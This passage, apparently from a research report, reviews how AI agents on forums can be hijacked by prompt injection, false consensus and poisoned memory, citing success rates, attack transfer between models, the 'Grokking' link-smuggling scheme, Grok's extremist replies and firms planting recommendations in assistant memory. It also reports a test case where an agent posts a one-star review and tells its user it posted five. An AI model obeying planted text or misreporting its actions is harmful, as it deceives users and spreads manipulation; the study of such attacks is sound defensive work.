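*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw itself. An attack program planted false information related to the agent's task and adjusted its approach according to the agent's reactions, with up to three attempts at each goal. On 576 test cases, it succeeded 32 per cent of the time when OpenClaw ran on Qwen3.5-Plus, 23 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 17 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate test on a simulated Reddit, it succeeded in 16 of 24 cases (67 per cent), which is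 compatible with a true rate of about 47 to 82 per cent. The program could examine the agent's responses in detail while developing its attacks. A campaign could do this with its own agent, but on a real forum it would see only what other people's agents did in public.

### Place, wording and model

Korgul and colleagues studied why some injections work better than others. They used copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted texts to make 630 tests. Six models released between February and August 2025 followed the planted text 25 per cent of the time on average. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 13 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 43 per cent. A low rate can also reflect limited ability. Llama 4 Maverick followed only 17 per cent of the planted texts, but it completed only 22 per cent of the ordinary tasks without an attack.

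An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked a planted link or button that led to the attacker's website. When the researchers tested both on the same email task, buttons succeeded 46 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and links only 6 to 9 per cent. Most forums let members post links but not working buttons, so the figures for links are a better guide to how often an attack in a comment could succeed.

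The position of the text mattered just as much. On the LinkedIn copy, three open-source models had to find out whether a job candidate could work in the European Union. Planted text succeeded 52 to 59 per cent of the time in the candidate's "About" section, but only 1 to 9 per cent of the time in the feed that the agents passed on the way. The agents apparently gave more weight to text where the answer was likely to be. The woman may therefore be at greater risk, because her agent visits the forum to read the posts and may treat them more like the "About" section, even though they are feed posts.

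Korgul and colleagues also adapted planted texts to two of the tasks, changing no more than a fifth of the wording. The average success rate rose from 3.3 to 18.6 per cent on the calendar task and from 6.7 to 16.7 per cent on a food delivery task. They warn against generalising from such a small sample. Campaign operators also seldom know what a stranger's agent has been told to do, though they could make a good guess on Moltbook, where the default instructions are public.

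Some planted texts included a claim that many others had already carried out the requested action. This was one of seven persuasion techniques in the study, each used in 540 runs, and it succeeded in 172 of its runs (32 per cent). The weakest technique, an appeal to shared identity, succeeded in 18 per cent. Apparent agreement may therefore make an agent more likely to obey an instruction as well as to believe a claim. The Arena gives less support for this idea, since invented endorsements there had a success rate of 3.5 per cent, about the middle of the range for the strategies participants tried.

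A forum's agents run on many different models, so a campaign would benefit from a text that works on most of them. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Korgul and colleagues found the same asymmetry, with attacks that had beaten GPT-5 working on the other five models 82.5 per cent of the time on average. A skilled attacker may therefore need only one text for a whole forum. In the Arena, one participant's template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with small changes.

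More capable models were not reliably safer. The Arena models' scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with how often attacks on them succeeded (−0.31, which could easily be chance). The company that trained the model seemed to matter more. An operator choosing a model for her agent learns little about its resistance to injection from its general test scores.

### Current models

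Many models released in 2026 resist injection much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 tries on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. It also reports that Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own browser software. That is impressive, though a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would have about a 7 per cent chance of the same perfect score. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on the external benchmark.

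OpenAI published prompt-injection test results for its GPT-5.6 models on 3 August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), an automated attacker typing directly into the chat succeeded against the Sol version only about 0.05 per cent of the time. When the instructions arrived through tools or outside content, the rate was 3.77 per cent, about 75 times higher. The higher rate is the relevant one for an agent reading forum comments, because those comments reach it through a tool.

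Results vary most among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares eleven of them on two sets of simulated tasks, using one fixed attack disguised as a message from the user. Several models almost never followed the attack's instructions, but two did so about a third of the time or more.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
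|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 tries | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 tries | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 tries | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with outside content | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's tests with outside content | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's tests with outside content | 2.94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One fixed attack, two task sets | 0.0% and 0.0% |
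| Kimi K3 | One fixed attack, two task sets | 0.0% and 0.2% |
| Beam | One fixed attack, two task sets | 3.1% and 3.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | One fixed attack, two task sets | 17.9% and 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One fixed attack, two task sets | 32.5% and 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | One fixed attack, two task sets | 43.4% and 45.4% |

These figures cannot be used to rank models across companies. A rate of zero against one fixed attack is a weaker result than 2 per cent against an attacker with 15 tries. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* makes a similar point about earlier results. Anthropic had reported that an attacker who adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts against a browser agent, while OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks. Anthropic's test was much harder, so its worse-looking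 figure does not show that its agent was less secure.

Repeated attempts also make an injection more likely to succeed. Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker that could try up to 200 times in each scenario. Single attempts seldom worked, but Reflection AI says the attacker could still succeed in most scenarios. In June, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which an AI assistant had survived 6,000 hacking attempts. He credits the laboratories' training with making injection much harder, but says 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage. The woman could delete a bad post, but other agents may already have saved its contents in their notes.

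### From success rates to captured agents

The following calculations illustrate how these percentages could scale on a forum, but they are not forecasts. If 10,000 agents read one planted post and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of obeying it, the Arena rate for Opus 4.5, then 10,000 × 0.005, or 50, would be expected to obey. If one agent reads 100 such posts and has a 99.5 per cent chance of resisting each, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

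Neither figure is a good forecast. The Arena's attackers could see the agent's conversation and tailor their text to it, which strangers on a forum usually can't do, so the real rate would be lower. But the 0.5 per cent also includes every failed draft on the way to a successful attack. A campaign could test drafts on its own copy of the model and post only the best one, which would raise the real rate. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, each against the model it had originally beaten, at least half worked again.

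The calculations also assume that each reading succeeds or fails independently. Agents that run on the same model have the same weaknesses, so a text that captures one of them will probably capture many. If one draft in a hundred works half the time and the other 99 never work, the average success rate is still 0.5 per cent. But if the campaign posts one of these drafts at random and 10,000 agents on the same model read it, the draft has a 99 per cent chance of capturing none of them and a 1 per cent chance of capturing about 5,000. The average is 50, although a result near 50 would be extremely unlikely.

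Similarly, the 39 per cent figure in this example assumes that the agent reads 100 drafts chosen independently. If it reads 100 copies of one draft, the chance of capture falls to about 1 per cent, because 99 in 100 drafts will fail however often the agent sees them. This second case roughly describes the Moltbook agents that fetched the same popular posts dozens of times.

Test results for Opus 4.5 also show that repeated attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rates would be about 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred. The measured rate is slightly lower than this at ten attempts and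 far lower at a hundred, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

On a forum where most agents run on the same few models, many injections are therefore likely to fail, but one is likely to hijack a large number of agents at once occasionally. A wider mix of models would help against crude attacks, but less against attacks that work on the strongest models, since those also tend to work on the rest.

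### Posting was rarely the goal

A manipulation campaign wants agents to post, vote for or endorse its message. Few of the published attack goals resemble this.

| Test | Size | Posting, voting or endorsing as the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Nine kinds of attack | Part of one kind, with two demonstrations |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 41 scenarios | One illustrated case, a false product review |
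| Korgul and colleagues | 630 tests | None; success was a click |
| Chen and colleagues | 3,876 attack tasks | None of the five detailed examples |
| Rong and colleagues | 30 attack goals on OpenClaw | None of the goals they name |

The Arena scenario closest to a manipulation campaign's aims involves product reviews. A user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. Text planted in an existing review leads the assistant to post a one-star review instead and tell the user it posted five stars. The attacker gets a false review from a real customer's account. Dziemian and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for this scenario.

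Elsewhere, the attackers' goals are mostly theft and damage. Rong and colleagues name data theft, running unauthorised code, and tampering with security settings and long-term memory. Reflection AI lists data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unintended payments as the harms in the Arena, which held further rounds between early 2026 and August. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which an agent might post a password on social media, but the harm was the leaked password.

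None of these tests measured how often an agent upvotes or repeats a stranger's message on a forum in response to planted instructions. This is the main gap in the red-teaming evidence, and the existing rates could be too high or too low for this behaviour. Agents may be easier to hijack here because posting is part of their normal work on a forum and a favourable remark about a water company looks harmless. Chen and colleagues' finding that resistance was weaker in messaging services than in payment services is consistent with this. But Zenity's test agents mostly ignored plain injections and responded better to stories.

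Safety testing at the laboratories leaves the same gap. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to run influence operations and, separately, for its resistance to injection. Reflection AI likewise had Gray Swan test whether Beam would write manipulative propaganda for a user and whether outsiders could hijack it. In the case of the woman's agent, the user is honest and a stranger is trying to get propaganda out of the agent. Testers could cover this case with existing methods by giving an agent a forum account and a standing instruction to take part, and making an upvote or a supportive reply the attacker's goal.

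## Persuasion without instructions: false consensus and polluted memory

A campaign can also try to persuade an agent with posts that contain no instructions, only false claims, like those from the thirty fake residents who said that the water supplier had failed a safety test.

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) sorts the web content that can manipulate a visiting agent into six classes and places this kind of persuasion alongside injection.

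| Class | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in parts of a page that people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording or framing, usually with no command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False material in the agent's notes or in documents it searches |
| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands, for instance to leak data |
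| Systemic | Groups of agents | Signals or fake identities that push many agents the same way |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Agent output that misleads or tires the person checking it |

Prompt injection covers most of the content injection and behavioural control classes. Persuasion begins with semantic manipulation, which works "without issuing overt commands", and lasts longer if the claim gets into the agent's memory. The thirty false residents would count as a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many. Franklin and colleagues list Sybil attacks under systemic traps. The classes also overlap, since semantic manipulation includes malicious instructions disguised as teaching material.

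The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept, but the paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. Its evidence for Sybil attacks on language models is an experiment by Cui and Du (2025), in which simulated agents under common control pushed a group towards a wrong answer.

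### Exposure, memory, behaviour

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of persuasion, which followed a false claim from a forum post to the advice an agent gave its user. The paper calls this route the exposure, memory, behaviour pathway. Exposure means that the post enters the text the model processes during a background run, along with social signals such as the author's rank and other members' comments. Memory means that the claim stays with the agent after the run, and behaviour means that it changes what the agent later does for its user.

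OpenClaw made it easy for claims to persist, because its background heartbeat runs shared a session with the user's conversation. If a user asks her agent a question at six o'clock, the thread it fetched at half past five may still be in the model's context. She has no reason to suspect this, since by default her chat window shows nothing from a background run unless the agent decides something needs her attention.

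An agent's short-term memory is the text of the current session, which lasts until the session resets. Its long-term memory is its saved notes, which carry over into every new session. A claim can get into these notes when the user asks the agent to save what it has learned. In some configurations, a model also picks out what is worth keeping before the software shortens an overlong session.

### The HEARTBEAT experiments

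Testing this on Moltbook would have exposed strangers' agents to false claims, so the researchers built an isolated copy from Moltbook's open-source code. They ran five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents had the same tools and settings but different personas: bold, cheerful, curious, wise and sceptical.

The researchers wrote nine scenarios in three domains. In the software scenarios, a post recommended a real package in a version with a known security flaw. In the financial ones, a post favoured one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out a weakness in that service's design. In the academic ones, the discussion mentioned papers that did not exist. The user later asked the agent a related question, such as which version to install. The researchers counted the agent as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or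 cited an invented paper.

In the first study, the researchers asked the question in the same session, right after the background run. They varied two social signals: authority (whether a moderator or an ordinary account wrote the post) and consensus (whether every comment endorsed the claim or at least one expressed doubt). The agents erred most often when both signals were present. Much of the effect remained when an ordinary account wrote the post, but a doubtful comment reduced it sharply.

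Consensus is also easier for a campaign to fake, since anyone who can open several accounts can make them agree. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of agreement, because every thread without consensus contained a doubter. The agents may have been responding to the doubter's warning rather than to the lack of consensus. A version of the thread with no comments would have helped to separate these effects.

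Persona made a large difference. The following table shows how often each agent gave a misled answer when both signals were present.

| Persona | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Cheerful | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| Curious | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Wise | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Sceptical | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The bold agent had the peak rate of 61 per cent, and the average without web search was about 47 per cent. The percentages are consistent with 36 runs per persona. If that is the number, the bold agent's true rate could be from about 45 to 75 per cent and the sceptical agent's from about 8 to 32 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers had written extreme personas. In the agents' files, they told the bold agent to take risks and shrug off warnings, and the sceptical one to ask for sources and distrust popular opinion.

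Web search helped little, partly because the agents could choose whether to use it. The average fell only from 47 to 44 per cent. In the financial scenarios, the average rose from 48 to 55 per cent, perhaps because the services were fictional and a search could not reveal their flaws.

The second study tested whether the claim survived into a new session. The agent read the planted post, did some unrelated tasks and then received a request to save its memories. The requests ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction to review the session and record useful findings, and none mentioned the planted claim. The researchers then started a new session and asked their question.

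In the first two studies, the heartbeat sent the agent directly to the planted post. In the third, the agent browsed a forum where only one post in twenty was planted and new harmless posts kept arriving. OpenClaw also trimmed older material from the session, as it normally does, so the claim could be gone from the session before anyone asked the agent to save anything.

| Request to save | Second study: claim saved | Misled later, without / with search | Third study: claim saved | Misled later, without / with search |
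|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% / 11.1% | 8.9% | 4.4% / 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% / 11.1% | 17.8% | 11.1% / 4.4% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% / 22.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% / 4.4% |
| Explicit review | 91.1% | 75.6% / 42.2% | 28.9% | 17.8% / 11.1% |

The runs without a save request serve as a control. The agents had read the same posts but saved nothing about them on their own initiative, and they never gave a misled answer in the new session. The wrong answers in the other runs therefore almost certainly came from the agents' notes. The woman's agent may be more exposed than the control agents because it writes notes as part of its routine, as if it had a permanent request to save.

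Web search helped more in the second study than in the first, especially with financial questions. After the most explicit save request, it reduced the share of misled answers from 73.3 to 20.0 per cent for financial questions, but only from 80.0 to 60.0 per cent for software questions. The researchers don't explain why search helped here and not in the first study. Perhaps a short note is easier to override than a thread full of endorsements that is still in the session.

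The third study is the closest to a real forum, and its rates are much lower. Even after the most explicit request, the agents saved the claim in 28.9 per cent of runs and later gave a misled answer in 17.8 per cent. Each figure appears to be based on 45 runs, so 17.8 per cent means eight misled answers, and the true rate could be from about 9 to 31 per cent. The agents also saved the claim more often after the polite request than after the direct instruction, probably by chance. Each run tested only one period of browsing, whereas an agent on a forum would encounter a persistent campaign many times.

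All the results come from one small model and the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A change proposed in mid-February would have removed background runs from the session when the agent found nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as heartbeats and conversations share a session, but they did not test a later version. Haiku 4.5 also classified the answers, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. This is a smaller problem, since it is usually clear which version or service an answer recommends.

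The experiments also measured private advice to a user, not public posts or votes. An agent that gives its user a false answer would probably give a forum member the same answer to the same question, but the researchers did not test this. Nor did they test whether an agent would bring up the false claim without being asked.

### How a claim loses its source

When the woman's agent reads a thread about the water supplier, the claim comes with a username, a date and other people's comments. The note the agent saves may say only that the supplier failed a safety test. A week later, the agent loads this note alongside notes about her street and her shop's opening hours, which she supplied herself, and nothing marks the safety test note as a stranger's claim. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering. An agent that had just searched the web would probably give her a link to check, but this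 one answers as if from its own knowledge, so she may trust the answer more.

Psychologists have found that people, too, can go on believing a message after forgetting that it came from an unreliable source. People may at least remember reading it somewhere, but an agent in a new session has only what the note contains. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that anyone who later checks a memory stored without its source can inspect only its surface content.

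The note can also make a claim sound more certain than the original post did. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts for agents. Kwon gave them five phrasings of a casual remark suggesting that an employee had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote all five as firm statements, while a simple store that kept the original words did not.

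Kwon then gave five models a false note about Alice's rank and had them decide whether to approve requests that depended on it. When the note was confident and gave no source, all five wrongly approved 81 per cent of the requests. The rate was the same when the note cited an invented official record. Attributing the claim to a user made a clear difference only for Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell to 47 per cent. But when Kwon changed the note to say Alice was "probably" an administrator, Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved none of the requests, and the other three approved 24 to 40 per cent.

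In this experiment, removing expressions of doubt did more damage than removing the source. Four of the five models also treated "reportedly" exactly like a plain statement, although a stronger model, GPT-5.4, almost always discounted hearsay. This matters on a forum, where a careful agent might well write that the supplier has reportedly failed a test. Kwon's scenarios were artificial and concerned decisions about access rights, so the percentages don't carry over to a forum.

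The same thing happened without an attacker. In some of Kwon's test conversations, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost that role in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept the old claim as a fact, and Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in 69 to 75 per cent of requests. A false claim in an agent's notes is therefore not proof of a campaign.

Models can sometimes distinguish what they read from what they produced. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six Gemma and Llama models and found that they identified an item's source almost perfectly when asked under simple conditions. After a delay, they did better on items from outside than on their own. The study concludes that this ability depends on how the conversation's memory is organised, which fits the idea that much of the problem lies in how an agent writes its notes.

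No one seems to have published a direct replication of the HEARTBEAT experiments on a stronger model. The same team's later paper, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), found that agents on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 acted on false memories in their files about nine times in ten or more, but the researchers had put those memories there with planted commands. The results suggest that stronger models still rely on their memory files, but do not show how often persuasion alone would get a claim into them.

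### How models respond to false agreement

Agreeing posts are much stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose an agent initially gives the claim about the water supplier a 1 per cent chance of being true, and residents are twice as likely to post it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent post doubles the odds, so ten raise them from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91 per cent. If one person wrote all ten, they should count as one post and raise the probability only to about 2 per cent.

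*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) also distinguishes independent corroboration from "correlated signals with a shared origin". An agent that sees only usernames and comments usually cannot tell them apart. Even a perfectly logical agent could therefore be badly wrong if it assumed that different accounts belonged to different people.

Psychologists have studied conformity to a majority since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch had volunteers compare the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted the experiment for six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model filled in the missing word in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. It then chose between two of the possible words and two fillers, first with no mention of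 other participants and then after being told that one, two, five or ten others had all picked the word it preferred less.

All six models moved towards the invented majority. When a model had often used both words itself, one other participant raised its rate of choosing the less favoured word by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49 points. Five participants were enough to produce nearly all of this increase. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models almost never switched to a word with a very different meaning.

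This is the best evidence that current frontier models respond to false agreement. It also suggests that a campaign may gain little from adding a sixth or tenth voice to a thread. But most of the sentences had several reasonable answers, so a model that changes its adjective to match other people has not necessarily made a mistake.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with one correct answer, after showing each model seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched from their own answer to the majority's in 13.3 per cent of cases, and in only 6.7 per cent when they reasoned step by step first. People conformed 32 per cent of the time in a comparable study. The smallest Llama model conformed 40.8 per cent of the time, but none of the other models exceeded 16.9 per cent.

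These rates are much lower than the 47 per cent in the first HEARTBEAT study, probably because the questions differed. A model can often solve a logic puzzle and see that the majority is wrong, but it cannot work out whether an unfamiliar financial service has a hidden flaw or whether a local water supplier failed a test last month. If this explanation is right, campaigns will mislead agents more easily about local, recent or obscure matters than about well-known facts.

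Conformity also depended on how Soffer and colleagues described the majority. It rose to 17.4 per cent when they described the majority as AI assistants like the model itself. When they described the majority as people, it was 11.8 per cent, which was not clearly different from the rate without labels. A campaign might therefore work slightly better on Moltbook, where accounts present themselves as agents, than on an ordinary forum.

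The two studies differ on whether one dissenter helps. In the HEARTBEAT experiments, a doubtful comment greatly weakened the effect. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, a participant from the majority's own group who gave the correct answer made almost no difference. When the model belonged to the majority's group and the dissenter did not, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent. These dissenters may have had less influence because they only gave a different answer, whereas the HEARTBEAT doubters wrote comments in a discussion. If so, an honest resident who questions the claim about the water supplier would protect agents better by explaining why than by just disagreeing.

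*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a much higher conformity rate from another simulation. In groups of 10 to 40 agents on GPT-4o-mini, 55 to 65 per cent conformed, with no clear effect of group size. The figure is hard to use because the agents that privately disagreed were told to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the experiment partly measured how well they followed instructions.

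*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found that agents' vocabulary converged under the influence of their feed, but that spreading a message over several sources had no reliable advantage over using one when exposure was equal. Extra accounts may therefore help a campaign mainly by showing agents its message more often. The HEARTBEAT experiments do not contradict this, because they compared unanimous comments with comments that included a doubter and did not vary the number of accounts.

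A campaign can also mislead agents with a single false page instead of a false majority. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), researchers gave agents an artificial internet to search and put one plausible but false page at the top of the results. This misled frontier models even though they could also reach pages with the correct information. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) similarly found that misleading documents with no planted instructions could lead research agents to false conclusions.

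Even true statements can mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was researching. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the agents' accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points and by as much as 17.3. On the woman's forum, the equivalent might be a true report that the water supplier failed a safety test in another town ten years ago. A fact-checker would have no reason to remove it, but her agent could use it to answer a question about the water in her street.

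## When an agent's public reply lends credibility

If the woman's agent answers a neighbour's question using that old report from another town, the neighbour sees a reply from a regular member of the forum rather than a claim from a stranger. This could help a campaign that lacks credibility a good deal. The best-documented cases come from Twitter, now X, where strangers have been steering automated accounts through replies since at least 2022.

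### Accounts that strangers could steer

In 2022, a website that lists remote jobs was running a Twitter bot on OpenAI's model GPT-3. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes how a few users made the bot repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases. It was an early hijacked agent, because its operator was honest but strangers chose its words. However, the strangers were joking, and the results were too absurd to persuade anybody.

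Two years later, the same weakness helped expose accounts that appeared to belong to a campaign. *Green Cicada Network* (2024), a report by the Australian security company CyberCX, describes at least 5,000 X accounts, most of them dormant, that were almost certainly controlled by a single system built on a language model. The system reworded ordinary users' posts on divisive, mostly American subjects and published them as new posts and replies. CyberCX linked the system to China but thought it was still under development and unlikely to have much political effect in its current form.

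D'Souza (2024), a media researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, gave examples of suspected Green Cicada accounts that other users had unmasked by replying with requests that the model treated as instructions. The accounts posted a stock response that identified them as AI, but there is no sign that anyone got them to argue for a different cause. The network seems to have survived the exposure. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes its return, with AI-assisted accounts that claimed to be Australian, American or Filipino but very likely came from China.

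### A barred link on a trusted account

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more attractive target because many people on X ask it what is true. When a user tags Grok in a reply, it answers publicly from its own account without anyone approving the text. Unlike the woman's agent, it normally waits to be tagged. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to respond, and about 80 per cent of the requests were replies in existing threads. Anyone can therefore bring Grok into a thread they choose, including their own.

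In September 2025, Nati Tal of the security company Guardio described how fraudsters were doing this, and named the technique "Grokking". The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. X allowed only text, images and video in paid adverts, so the fraudsters could not put a link in the main part of an advert.
2. They promoted videos with adult content as bait and put the link in a small field that X apparently did not scan.
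3. Someone replied to the advert and asked Grok about the video's source. According to ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), the fraudsters used another account for this.
4. Grok found the link and published it in its reply, directly below the advert.

The links led to fake security checks, software that steals information and other malicious content. Grok received an ordinary question and answered it correctly, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could have published the link. The person asking was part of the scheme, unlike an honest user whose agent picks up planted content. But xAI, which ran Grok, did not intend to advertise malware.

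Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this over a few days, each publishing hundreds or even thousands of similar posts until X suspended it, which implies at least tens of thousands of posts. Paid promotion brought the adverts hundreds of thousands of impressions, and Tal reported millions for one post. An impression means only that the advert appeared on somebody's screen. The Hacker News gives no figures for how many people saw Grok's replies, opened the links or lost anything as a result.

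Grok's replies could have reached far fewer people than the adverts did. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. A reply beneath a heavily promoted video probably got more, but normally only people who opened the thread would have seen it. Tal also argued that Grok's reply improved the linked site's standing with search engines, but he offered no measurements. According to ForkLog, he had told X about the problem.

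### Grok's extremist posts

Two months before the Grokking reports, Grok had published antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI partly blamed other people's posts, writing that an update had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. But xAI said it had caused this susceptibility itself by accidentally putting a set of old instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The instructions stayed in use for 16 hours.

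xAI says it tested the instructions to find out which ones caused the trouble. It identified three: one told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. In xAI's account, these led Grok to give earlier posts in a thread priority over its usual standards, and so to reinforce any hate speech already there. The company did not publish the test results in its statement.

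Musk put more of the blame on the people who had talked to Grok. He wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and, PolitiFact reports, too eager to please and be manipulated. Neither explanation easily accounts for all the replies, because Engadget reports that some contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. Nothing in xAI's statement suggests an organised campaign.

The case still matters for agents with honest operators, because an instruction to match the tone of a conversation looks harmless. The woman might well give her agent a similar instruction so that it fits in on the forum. If xAI's diagnosis is right, thirty angry posts about the water supplier could then influence both how her agent writes about the supplier and what it states as fact.

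### Product recommendations planted in memory

Some companies have tried to get lasting recommendations from assistants that other firms run. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different texts meant to influence what an assistant remembers. The texts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses sold security products.

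The companies' websites had buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests included whole passages of marketing copy. An assistant that saved this information could favour the company weeks later, when the visitor had forgotten the button. Ready-made tools for adding these buttons were freely available, and their makers advertised them as a way to gain a presence in AI memory.

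The companies' text reached the assistant as part of the visitor's message, while a forum comment reaches an agent through a tool. Developers train models to give users' requests more weight than outside text, so the button may be more effective than a comment. Microsoft did not measure how often the requests worked. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. The 50 texts therefore show that businesses are trying to plant recommendations, but not how many assistants now contain one.

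Assistants usually give recommendations in private, but if an agent with the same memory also posts on a forum, the company's preferred answer could appear there as the agent's own advice. Microsoft also raises the possibility, which it did not observe, that an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust the comments on it. A campaign could then comment on that site to benefit from a recommendation that someone else had planted.

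### The search for a political case

No one seems to have documented a political campaign getting someone else's agent to post its message in public. Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for known patterns, used Gemini to sort the results and checked the final ones by hand. Most of the instructions they found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, and none of the categories Google lists is political.

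Malicious examples rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google found little sophistication in them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this work with a study by the security company Forcepoint and says neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggested organised tools. These findings are not strong evidence that political attempts are rare, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and Google searched for commands, so it would have missed false claims like those of the thirty fake residents.

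The closest political example is a set of websites that the Israeli government pays for. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for a time, runs them through his firm, Clock Tower X. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* counts at least 11, each with its own name and apparent purpose. The firm's contract calls for websites and content that affect how chatbots frame their answers. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the contract is worth $46.5 million and that most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, which makes sense if their main readers are machines.

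Journalists got different results when they tested whether this works. Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The answer was "Yes", with one of Parscale's sites as the top source, and Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. The two outlets tested different products, so both results may be right. A citation does not show that the site changed the answer, because Perplexity might have said yes without it.

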